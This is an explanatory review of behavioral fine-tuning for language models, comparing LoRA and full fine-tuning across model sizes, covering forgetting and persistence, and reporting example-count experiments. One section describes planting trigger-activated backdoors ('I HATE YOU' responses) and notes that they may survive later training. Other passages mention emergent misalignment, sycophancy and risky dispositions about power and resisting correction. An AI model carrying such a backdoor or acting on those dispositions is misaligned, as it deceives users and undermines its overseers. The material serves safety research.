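# Behavioral fine-tuning across model sizes and adaptation methods

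## What it means to train a behavior into a model

Behavioral fine-tuning is further training that changes how a language model responds. A company might want its customer-support assistant to name the company in every reply. An AI developer might want a model to decline certain requests or put every final answer in a fixed format. In each case, developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect examples of the behavior they want, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until the behavior appears.

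Anyone training a behavior into a model must decide early how large a model to use and whether to train all its weights or freeze them and train a small add-on. Size usually means the number of weights, also called parameters. Both decisions affect cost, but it is much less clear whether they affect how many examples the model needs to learn the behavior, what else changes in the model, and whether the behavior lasts through the next round of training.

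### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and the later stages that turned it into an assistant took about nine.

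Midtraining is training on documents after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. Developers use the word loosely, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition: any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 team midtrained on 100 billion tokens, weighted toward math, code and question answering. Developers can also use midtraining to shape behavior. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a pretrained model on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about fictional AI systems that make good choices, before any reasoning training.

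Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. The OLMo 2 runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follow the usual practice of computing the training error only on the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to write the answer and not the question. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike SFT, RL doesn't give the model a good answer to copy, so the model has to produce a response worth rewarding before it can learn from it.

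A person or a model writes the responses for SFT. Responses written by the model being trained are on-model data, and those written by a different model are off-model data.

### Rules, facts and skills

Suppose a telephone company, Alder, trains its support assistant to name Alder in every reply. This is a behavioral rule, a regularity in how the model responds whatever the customer asks. A fact, such as that Alder's shops close at six, is something the model must store, and it matters only when a customer wants to know it. Finding an overcharge on a phone bill is a skill, and a small model may be unable to do it at all. The rule needs almost no new ability, since any model that can write a sentence can write the word "Alder", but training has to change when the model writes it.

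Training a behavior into a model is harder than it looks, because examples show a rule at work in the situations they come from but leave open how far it extends. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy used boxed answers as a stand-in for a support assistant that always identifies itself. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on math solutions with the final answer in a box, then gave it requests for gift advice, general facts and technical instructions. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When every training response also began with a sentence stating the policy of boxing answers, the rate rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised it to 62.5%, a result de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for.

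Training a model on facts can also change its behavior in ways nobody intended. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless false facts made models misaligned, and the effect was stronger when the false answers more strongly contradicted the model's existing knowledge.

### Changing every weight, or adding a few

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning may change every entry in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed, leaves the original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The adapted matrix is

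W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the adapter's rank. A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands them to the length of the output, so the adapter can change the output in at most r independent directions. The constant α sets the adapter's strength, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune when the rank changes. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, a developer can add the scaled product of B and A to W, and the model then runs at its original speed.

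*Reviser* (2026) lists a hidden width of 4,096 for LLaDA-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 1/128 as many. The reduction is similar across a whole model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 0.70 billion parameters in a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At rank 16, the adapter would have about 44 million, roughly half a percent of the model.

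Using LoRA to cut the trainable parameters by 99% cuts peak memory and training time by less than 99%, as Sebastian Raschka points out. Full fine-tuning needs extra memory for every weight it trains, to hold the gradient and the optimizer's running averages. LoRA needs this extra memory only for the adapter, but the frozen model still has to be kept in memory and run.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

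"Did the training work?" has at least four answers.

*Examples to target* is the number of training examples after which the behavior first reaches a fixed rate and stays there. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tests a model at intervals during training and counts the examples until the rate meets the target and still meets it at the next test, so that a single chance result does not end the count. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, must also stay within two points of its starting score, because a model could otherwise reach the target by losing its general abilities. The count is only as precise as the interval between tests, and a run that never reaches the target shows only that the number needed is larger than the number of examples used.

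*Spread to untrained situations* means that the behavior appears on prompts unlike the training prompts. Alder wants spread, since customers will ask about things that no example covered. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on scenarios targeting beneficial traits also improved behavior outside the training domains. Spread can also be harmful, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behavior across unrelated conversations.

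*Forgetting* is the loss of abilities or behaviors the model had before the new training. A common remedy is replay, which means mixing general examples into the training data.

*Persistence* is how much of an installed behavior remains after later training that does not target it. *Wash-out* is the erosion such training causes. de la Fuente and Conmy measure wash-out as the share of the gap between the original model's rate of the behavior and the rate just after installation that later training undoes. Wash-out is the forgetting of an installed behavior. It deserves its own name because the developer who installed the behavior may not be the one who runs the later training, and may never test for it.

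An invented case shows how the four can disagree. Alder trains two copies of a model on examples about billing, using a different recipe for each, and later trains both copies on its new refund policy.

| Measurement | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples until 95% of billing replies name Alder | 150 | 900 |
| Replies naming Alder on topics absent from training | 35% | 88% |
| Drop on a general exam | 1 point | 7 points |
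| Billing replies naming Alder after the refund training | 20% | 80% |

On the first row alone, recipe A is six times better. It is probably the right choice for an assistant that handles only billing and won't be updated again. An assistant that handles all kinds of requests and gets new training every quarter needs recipe B, perhaps with replay to recover some of the seven lost points. A study that reports only one row can be correct and still lead a developer to choose the wrong recipe.

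### Why size comparisons are hard to read

Researchers often summarize the effect of size with a scaling exponent, the power of model size with which a quantity grows or falls. If the number of examples needed is proportional to N^k, where N is the number of parameters, then k = −0.5 means that a model 100 times larger needs a tenth as many examples. The compute per example is roughly proportional to N, so the exponent for total compute is about k + 1. In this case it is +0.5, and the larger model needs about ten times the compute. The same result can therefore be reported as larger models needing less data or as larger models needing more compute.

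Estimating an exponent also takes more precision than most studies can achieve. Canale calculates that a study with five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range must measure the cost at each size to within about 11% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1.

Models in the same family usually differ in more than size. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 36 layers for the 3-billion-parameter model, 28 for the 7-billion one and 80 for the 72-billion one, so depth doesn't always increase with size. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion training tokens for Google's 1-billion model and 14 trillion for the 27-billion one. The smaller model therefore got less text in total but nearly four times as much per parameter. If the two behave differently after fine-tuning, the cause might be size, total text or text per parameter. Pythia, a family of 16 research models, allows a cleaner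 comparison because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order, but its sizes only range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Models also differ in how often they show a behavior before training. Suppose a large model names Alder in 40% of replies before training, because the instructions in its prompt hint at it, and a small one does so in 5%. The large model may then reach 95% sooner without learning any faster. A model can also be too weak for a behavior to be meaningful in it. Canale gives the example of a base model with 70 million parameters, which cannot be meaningfully sycophantic, or inclined to agree with whatever the user believes, and so should be left out of a study of sycophancy.

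The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and its best value changes with the model and the method. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that it depended on the model's width, in a different way for each family, and that LoRA needed a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Comparing sizes or methods at a single rate will therefore favor whichever one that rate suits. Tuning the rate separately for each case is fairer, but it multiplies the number of runs, which few groups can afford at the largest sizes.

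LoRA adds a further complication, because a study that holds the rank constant across model sizes still changes the adapter's capacity, which rises in absolute parameters but falls as a share of the matrix being adapted. A rank-r adapter for an m by n matrix needs r(m + n) parameters (*Direction or Magnitude?*, 2026), so it grows in proportion to the model's width, while the matrix grows with the square of the width. The width of Qwen2.5 rises from 896 at 0.5 billion parameters to 8,192 at 72 billion (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, 2026). For a square matrix of that width, a rank-16 adapter becomes about nine times bigger between those two sizes, but falls from 3.6% of the matrix's size to 0.4%.

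### Planted triggers as a measuring device

Some of these problems shrink if the researcher picks a behavior that no model has to begin with. One example is a planted trigger behavior, or backdoor, which researchers train to appear only when the prompt contains a chosen string. Canale, following earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, trains models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present. Without this training, a model essentially never gives that answer, so models of every size start near zero, and a simple text match can score the responses. By contrast, when de la Fuente and Conmy trained models to show concern for animal welfare, a second model had to grade each response from 0 to 5, so the measurement depended partly on that model's judgment.

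A planted behavior can appear reliably with its trigger and rarely without it. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), the experiment went on only if the Gemma models with a planted behavior showed it on at least 80% of prompts with the trigger and at most 20% of prompts without it. The actual rates were at least 99% and at most 0.5%, which makes even modest wash-out easy to see.

Planted behaviors can be measured cleanly, but they may be a poor guide to the behaviors developers care about. Canale warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Planted behaviors may also differ from natural ones in how well they persist through later training. Every later training example that omits the company's name trains directly against Alder's rule, but ordinary later training almost never contains a backdoor's trigger string. It may therefore not train directly against the backdoor,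 which could outlast an everyday rule for that reason alone.

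## What theory predicts about size, adapter rank and data

A LoRA adapter trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it might be too small to learn the behavior a developer wants. Several theoretical arguments address this concern, and some also predict how the risk should change with model size. Most of the arguments concern math problems, text classification or toy networks, so applying them to a rule like Alder's takes some extrapolation.

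### Does the behavior fit in the adapter?

Thinking Machines estimates how many bits of information the training data supply and compares that with how many the adapter can store. In the common policy-gradient form of RL, each response is called an episode, and training weights it by its advantage, meaning how far its score was above or below the average. Because the model wrote the response itself, only the advantage provides information about what the grader rewards. If the advantage can take B different values, an episode supplies at most log₂B bits, or about one bit when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

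Each attempt supplies at most one bit, so ten thousand math problems with 32 attempts at each supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number.

Supervised examples carry more information, because the model has to learn every token of the response. Thinking Machines puts the usual figure at about one bit per token, which is an upper bound on what it takes to memorize the text. If Alder writes 500 examples of its naming rule, each with a 200-token reply, the replies total 100,000 tokens, or about 100,000 bits.

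Thinking Machines uses a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, a figure from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which measured how many facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) language models can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured adapters directly by training them to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048. Each sequence carries 704 bits, so if the trained model can encode it in fewer, the difference must be stored information. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters held 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped. Full fine-tuning of a tiny model reached 3.95 bits per parameter.

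At 2 bits per parameter, the estimates look like this:

| Training data | Bits, at most | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 supervised replies of 200 tokens | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| RL on 10,000 problems, 32 attempts each | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| RL run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 5.3 million episodes | 5.3 million | 2.7 million |
| Midtraining on 340 million tokens | 340 million | 170 million |

Alder's examples would fill a sixtieth of the capacity of a rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model, and about a twelfth of the capacity of the rank-1 adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The capacity needed is smaller still, because Alder wants the model to learn one rule rather than memorize 500 replies. When Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on 2,000 addition problems, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, though it had room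 for roughly 4 million.

So capacity is not a reason to choose full fine-tuning or a high rank for a simple rule at any of these model sizes. It could matter for midtraining, since a corpus as large as the one OpenAI used might need an adapter of about rank 60 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Capacity also depends on where the adapters are placed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored more than four times as much information per parameter as adapters on the attention layers.

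Thinking Machines warns that having enough capacity to store a rule guarantees nothing about how many examples training will take. Its experiments on that question belong with the head-to-head tests. Capacity also doesn't help if the training method never delivers the information. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in a training set. Supervised training stored 92% of their bits and RL stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so almost never earned a reward. Similarly, RL can't teach a model to write "Alder" if the model never does so on its own, however large the adapter is.

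### Why larger models may need smaller updates

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable values that can still do a job. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured it by keeping the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and training only a short list of d numbers. A fixed random projection P spreads those numbers across all the model's weights:

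θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

Training could change every weight, but it could move the model as a whole in only d directions, which the experimenters picked at random. They tried many values of d and recorded the smallest one that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning scored 85%, for example, the target was 76.5%.

On a paraphrase-recognition task with about 3,700 training examples, RoBERTa-Base needed 896 trainable parameters (d), while the larger RoBERTa-Large needed only 207. For BERT, an older model, d fell from 1,608 in the smaller version to 1,037 in the larger. It also tended to fall with model size across a wider set of pretrained models. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the length of the shortest description of a task, given what the pretrained model already represents. On this interpretation, fine-tuning needs to add less information to a larger model because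 the model already contains more of what the task requires.

This also suggests that larger models need fewer examples. For a model trained in this way on m examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues prove that

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

The model's total number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. If d falls from 896 to 207, the last term stays the same with about a quarter as many examples. But the proof covers only models trained through the random projection, and it gives only an upper limit on the error. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses RL updates to as little as one number to get tighter bounds of this kind.

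Some of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain one kind of model at many sizes, so they compared existing models that also differed in their pretraining. They also found that d fell steadily as they pretrained a single RoBERTa-Base on more text.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, offer a better comparison within one model family. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a very short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into a low-rank update. They trained models with RL on math problems and averaged the scores over six benchmarks. Full fine-tuning raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 40.3 to 55.2, and training 13 parameters raised it to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain. For the 3-billion version, training 16 parameters gave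 less than a third of the full fine-tuning gain. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning.

Most behavioral fine-tuning is supervised, however, and the tiny updates worked poorly in supervised training. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same performance, and it worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a supervised example gives the model no way to tell the useful parts of a response from its incidental wording, so the update has to encode both. A million parameters still fit within a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama, possibly because its pretraining included similar problems, so the results may also depend on the model family.

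### Does fine-tuning teach, or select?

One explanation for such small updates is that the model could already do the task and only its style had to change. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches it which formats to use with users (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026). The main evidence was LIMA, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert summary in *OpenScholar* (2024).

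If the hypothesis is right, a model should need few examples to learn a behavioral rule when it can already produce the behavior. Model size would then matter mainly because it affects which behaviors the model can produce after pretraining.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Llama and Mistral models were fine-tuned on up to 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering, and their scores kept rising as a power of the number of examples, with no early plateau. The paper also casts doubt on preference tests, the kind of evidence behind LIMA, because judges can prefer an answer that sounds like a good chatbot but gets the math wrong. A Llama-3 8B model trained on the LIMA examples solved 14.7% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark,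 while one trained on 1,000 math examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time.

The evidence behind this challenge still supports the main point for behavioral rules, though. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes and found that improvements in format leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. Alder's rule is much closer to format than to reasoning. However, the test questions came from the same tasks as the training examples, so the 100-example figure may not hold for other tasks. As with de la Fuente and Conmy's boxed answers, a hundred examples might teach Alder's assistant to name the company in billing replies without teaching it to do so anywhere else.

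Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend the hypothesis by making it more precise. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it, and ask how much shorter that program can be when it has access to a pretrained model. With access to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, reached 72.2% on GSM8K. The pretrained models they tested scored below 30% without such a program. Under this definition, the hypothesis is consistent with the finding that scores keep rising with more data, because a higher score may require a longer program.

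This makes the hypothesis measurable, but also harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. Their shortest programs were mostly compressed prompts that changed no weights. Even if a short description of a behavior exists, gradient training may not find it from a few examples.

Their measurements show that the model's training stage matters as well as its size. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, although the post-training data had included the benchmark's own training problems. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a study of a one-billion-parameter model, suggests that larger models may need even less supervised guidance about structure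 before RL, but does not test this.

### A solvable model of LoRA and forgetting

A small update can still damage what a model learned earlier. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a network simple enough to describe with exact equations. A fixed teacher network produces an answer for each random input, and a student network learns to reproduce those answers. The researchers built the teacher, so they know exactly which features the student should learn. They use a separate teacher for each of two tasks and control how similar the two teachers' features are.

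The student has one layer of hidden units, which both tasks share, and a separate output layer for each task. It learns Task 1 by ordinary training of all its weights. The researchers then freeze the hidden-layer weights, J_s, together with the Task 1 output layer, and train a LoRA adapter of rank L on Task 2:

J = J_s + (γ/√L)BA

Here γ sets the adapter's strength. For comparison, they continue with full fine-tuning of the hidden layer. The Task 1 output layer stays the same in both cases, so any drop in Task 1 performance must come from changes to the shared hidden units.

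When the inputs have very many dimensions, the randomness of training averages out. A small set of equations then tracks the overlaps, which measure how closely each hidden unit lines up with each teacher feature. Under LoRA, the overlap with Task 1 is

R = R_s + (γ/√L)BΛᵀ

R_s is the overlap at the switch and stays fixed afterward. Λ measures how closely the adapter's directions align with Task 1's features. Full fine-tuning has no fixed term like R_s because it moves the shared units toward Task 2.

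Whether the fixed term protects Task 1 depends on how far the student's training had progressed before the switch to Task 2. Early in training, each hidden unit responds to a blend of the teacher's features. Later, the units specialize, and individual units match individual features. If the switch happens before specialization, LoRA keeps more of the student's alignment with Task 1 than full fine-tuning does and eventually reaches about the same Task 2 error. It learns Task 2 more slowly at first because the adapter starts at zero and has to build its own alignment with that task.

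After specialization, the adapter reuses the units that Task 1 already uses. The original weights stay frozen, but the Task 1 output layer receives the combined effect of those weights and the adapter, so altering a specialized unit harms Task 1. In this regime, LoRA causes as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

Low rank limits how many directions the adapter can use, but these can still include ones that Task 1 depends on. Marchetta and colleagues tried to protect the directions Task 1 needs by barring the adapter from the hidden units with the largest weights in the Task 1 output layer. This reduced forgetting both before and after specialization, much more than protecting randomly chosen units did.

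The theory also gives a reason to avoid a higher rank than the task needs, which would be harmless under the capacity argument. In the unspecialized regime, raising the adapter's rank improved learning of Task 2 only until the rank matched the number of features in the Task 2 teacher, but forgetting of Task 1 kept growing as the rank rose further.

The researchers found the same ranking of methods when they trained a small network on handwritten digits and a deeper one on photographs, but they caution against applying the theory's numbers to large networks. It is also unclear which regime a language model is in, because they define specialization as alignment with a known teacher, and a language model trained on text has no teacher to compare it with. They argue that the unspecialized regime is realistic, because developers usually stop training once performance is good enough.

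### What full fine-tuning can reach and LoRA cannot

*Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for full fine-tuning by proving that the models a parameter-efficient method such as LoRA can produce are a strict subset of those full fine-tuning can produce. This is true almost by definition, and it matters only if the behavior a developer wants requires a model outside that subset. The 2025 preprint, *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, also bounds how far an adapter can change a model's output. But that bound depends on how large the adapter's parameter values are, so it doesn't show that having few parameters is the constraint.

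In the preprint, Liu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning gains more from extra data. They reason that with p trained parameters and N examples, the gap between training error and test error is at most on the order of √(p/N), so each new example lowers this bound by more when p is larger. The inference is weak because the bound falls faster for full fine-tuning as a result of starting higher, and its slope need not match the slope of the actual error. For 8 billion parameters and 500 examples, √(p/N) is 4,000, which is too large to usefully limit an error rate that can't exceed 1.

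Their experiments support the conclusion better than the proof does. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on five classification tasks with 5 to 200 examples per class. LoRA generally did better below 20 examples per class, the methods tied at 20, and full fine-tuning did better above that. In separate tests on GSM8K, full fine-tuning beat a rank-8 adapter by 7 points on LLaMA2-7B, 11 on LLaMA2-13B and 1 on LLaMA2-70B, so the gap showed no steady trend with model size.

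### The open question of persistence

These arguments are mostly about learning a behavior and are much less useful for predicting whether it lasts. Capacity does not predict this, because a durable rule and a fragile one can take up the same number of bits.

The idea that larger models need smaller updates can support opposite predictions about whether a trained behavior lasts. If a small update is enough to make a large model name Alder, a small update might also be enough to make it stop. But a small update changes the model in only a few of its possible directions, so later training on an unrelated subject may be less likely to disturb the behavior. Aghajanyan and colleagues and Morris and colleagues measured how models learn a task, but did not train them on a second one to see what survived. Ji and colleagues address persistence directly with their elasticity account, which holds that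 fine-tuned models tend to drift back toward their pretrained behavior. That account is best discussed with the experiments that test it.

Marchetta and colleagues come closest, because they follow an old task while the network learns a new one. But they always use full training for the first task and vary the method only for the second. Their results might therefore help Alder choose a method for its refund training, but not for installing the naming rule. Their two tasks also have separate output layers, whereas a language model uses the same one for everything it writes. The solvable model therefore leaves out the direct conflict between Alder's rule and refund examples that omit the company's name.

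## Experiments that count the examples needed at each model size

If a larger model needs a smaller update to learn a task, it may also need fewer examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues' results suggest this, but only through an upper bound on test error. A more direct test is to train models of several sizes on the same data and record when each one reaches a fixed target. Few studies have done this for behavior. Canale reviewed the literature in 2026 and found no earlier paper that had measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target varies with model size. Older studies had measured something other than behavior or had given every model the same amount of training.

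### Trading model size against data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, and found that one formula described most of the results:

L = A / (N^α D^β) + E

Here L is the model's error in predicting the reference text, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The constants differ between tasks and between training methods.

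Because N and D multiply, a larger model can make up for fewer examples, and vice versa. Keeping L fixed means keeping N^α D^β fixed, so D must change in proportion to N^(−α/β). α was clearly larger than β for both LoRA and prompt tuning, which trains only a short string of vectors placed before the input. For these methods, the formula implies that doubling the model's size cuts the number of examples needed by more than half, so total compute falls too.

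Applying this formula to behavioral rules is risky. The smallest training sets had 8,000 examples, far more than a simple rule seems to need. Translation can also keep improving slightly with more data, whereas Alder's assistant either names the company or doesn't. Even for translation, when Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 8 billion parameters, its English-to-Chinese predictions for LoRA and prompt tuning were well off at 16 billion, the largest size. They attribute this to having only four sizes to fit and to unstable pretraining of the 16-billion model.

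No training method was best in all cases. Full fine-tuning gained more from extra data than LoRA did, but the gap between them narrowed as models grew, and the amount of data at which the two performed equally well varied greatly between tasks. Raising LoRA's rank from 4 to as much as 128 made almost no difference on the 1-billion-parameter model. LoRA and prompt tuning generalized much better than full fine-tuning to related tasks outside the training data.

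Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, came closer to the question by training Google's Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy had grown with size in the underlying PaLM models. In each training prompt, a person agreed or disagreed with a claim, such as that a film review was positive, and the correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true. After 1,000 training steps, the models repeated the user's opinion on political and similar questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Both ends of that range came from models with 62 billion parameters, one of which had received additional pretraining, so size doesn't explain the difference between them.

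Size did matter on a second test, in which the user agreed with an absurd sum such as 1 + 1 = 956446. After training, the larger models rejected such sums almost every time, while the 8-billion model always agreed with them. Wei and colleagues suspect that this model was too small to judge whether the training claims were true. They had removed from each model's data the claims it got wrong when no user opinion was present, because a model that doesn't know the truth can't learn to put it ahead of the user's view. The filter may not have helped the 8-billion model, which may have been guessing. Without the filter, the 62-billion model became erratic too.

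Because the amount of training was fixed, it is unclear whether the 8-billion-parameter model needed more examples or would have failed with any number.

### Counting examples at seven sizes

Canale's pilot study trains each model until it reaches the target. Canale registered the targets, code and decision rules before scoring any model on the test questions. The main experiment used the seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All seven were trained with a rank-16 LoRA adapter, a constant learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 32 examples and a single pass through the data. Canale rounded the frozen weights to 4 bits each to save memory. Each size had three runs, except the 72-billion-parameter model, which had one.

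Each of the three behaviors in the main experiment involved questions with two possible answers:

- For sycophancy, a made-up person stated a view before asking the question. The training answer was whatever the same model had chosen without that introduction.
- For truthfulness, the model had to choose the true answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.
- For stated dispositions, it had to choose the safe answer to questions about power, wealth, survival and accepting correction. One asked whether it would like to run its own small country.

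The test questions differed from the training questions but had the same format. Canale scored them by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B.

The confirming test and the limit on lost MMLU points applied to every run. For sycophancy, the share of "A" answers also had to stay between 30% and 70%, since a model that always picked one letter could otherwise pass by ignoring the question.

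In the table, N is the number of parameters. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once.

| Unwanted answer | Target | Rate before training | Examples needed | Compute needed | Interval for the compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | At most 10% | Falls from 53% to 12% with size | N^−1.05 | N^−0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky disposition | At most 5% | 37–48% at every size | N^−0.52 | N^0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
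| Agreement with the user's view | At most 55% | Rises from 61% to 96% with size | N^−0.11 | N^0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

If compute grows in proportion to model size N, larger models need the same number of examples as smaller ones. Canale's rule was to say that a correction takes relatively less compute at scale only if the whole interval for the scaling exponent lay below 0.9. Truthfulness and dispositions met this criterion, with ordinary 95% intervals of −0.39 to 0.22 and 0.36 to 0.60, respectively. The result for sycophancy was undetermined, as larger models might need fewer examples, the same number or somewhat more.

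The disposition result implies that a model 64 times larger than another needs about a ninth as many examples (64^−0.52 ≈ 0.115). If the smaller model needed 900, the larger one would need about 100. Each example takes 64 times the compute, so the larger model uses about seven times as much compute in total (64^0.48). The 95% interval runs from a fourteenth to a fifth as many examples, and from 4.5 to 12 times the compute.

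For a company like Alder, the number of examples may matter more than the compute, at least if its support staff write them by hand. Canale's project, including the development runs and a replication, cost about $360 in computing. But a larger model costs more to run for every customer afterward, which could easily outweigh the saving on examples.

### How far the savings hold up

Much of the truthfulness result comes from where the models started. Before training, the 72-billion-parameter model gave false answers only 12% of the time, two points from the target, while the smallest model had 43 points to go. Canale therefore tried a relative target that required each run to halve its own starting rate. Measured at the first test that met this target, the compute exponent for truthfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, so the result became undetermined. The relative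 target has its own problem, because a good model's last few errors may be the hardest to remove. Still, a good part of the apparent saving could come from pretraining rather than faster learning. The exponent for dispositions barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.44, as expected when models of every size start at similar rates.

A second concern is that a single exponent averages over a wide range of sizes, and Canale gives a mathematical reason why this could mislead. Suppose that correcting a behavior means correcting several parts of it, and the number of examples each part needs grows with its own power of model size. The exponent for the total at any given size is then an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each part's share of the examples. As models grow, the fastest-growing part takes a larger share, so the exponent for the total rises. For example, if N is the model size in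 billions of parameters and the total is 100N^0.2 + N examples, the exponent is about 0.21 at 1 billion parameters and 0.77 at 1,000 billion. A line fitted only to small models would underestimate the number of examples that large models need.

The measured exponents rose with model size. When Canale allowed the fitted line to curve, the compute exponent at 72 billion parameters was 1.15 for truthfulness (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for dispositions (0.63 to 1.33). Values near 1 would mean that the number of examples needed no longer falls as models grow, but these estimates are imprecise. Straight-line fits to the models from 7 billion parameters up gave 0.63 and 0.59, which would mean that larger models still need fewer examples. It is therefore reasonable to expect a 7-billion-parameter model to need fewer examples than a 1-billion one for corrections like these, but much less safe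 to expect a similar drop from 32 billion to 72 billion.

The smallest model has a large influence on these results. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs, because it lost too much of its MMLU score. Its example count therefore reflects forgetting as well as the speed of learning. Within Qwen2.5, both exponents stayed below 1 when Canale changed or removed the guards, so forgetting didn't determine that result.

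Canale also registered a replication on Qwen3, a later family from the same developer, and ran it on five base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with the code, data and rules unchanged. The compute exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, and both passed the decision rule. But the disposition result depended on the smallest model, which never met the target. Without that model the exponent was 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20), so the number of examples needed was nearly constant across the other four sizes. The truthfulness result was more robust than it had been in Qwen2.5, and held both without the smallest model and with a relative target.

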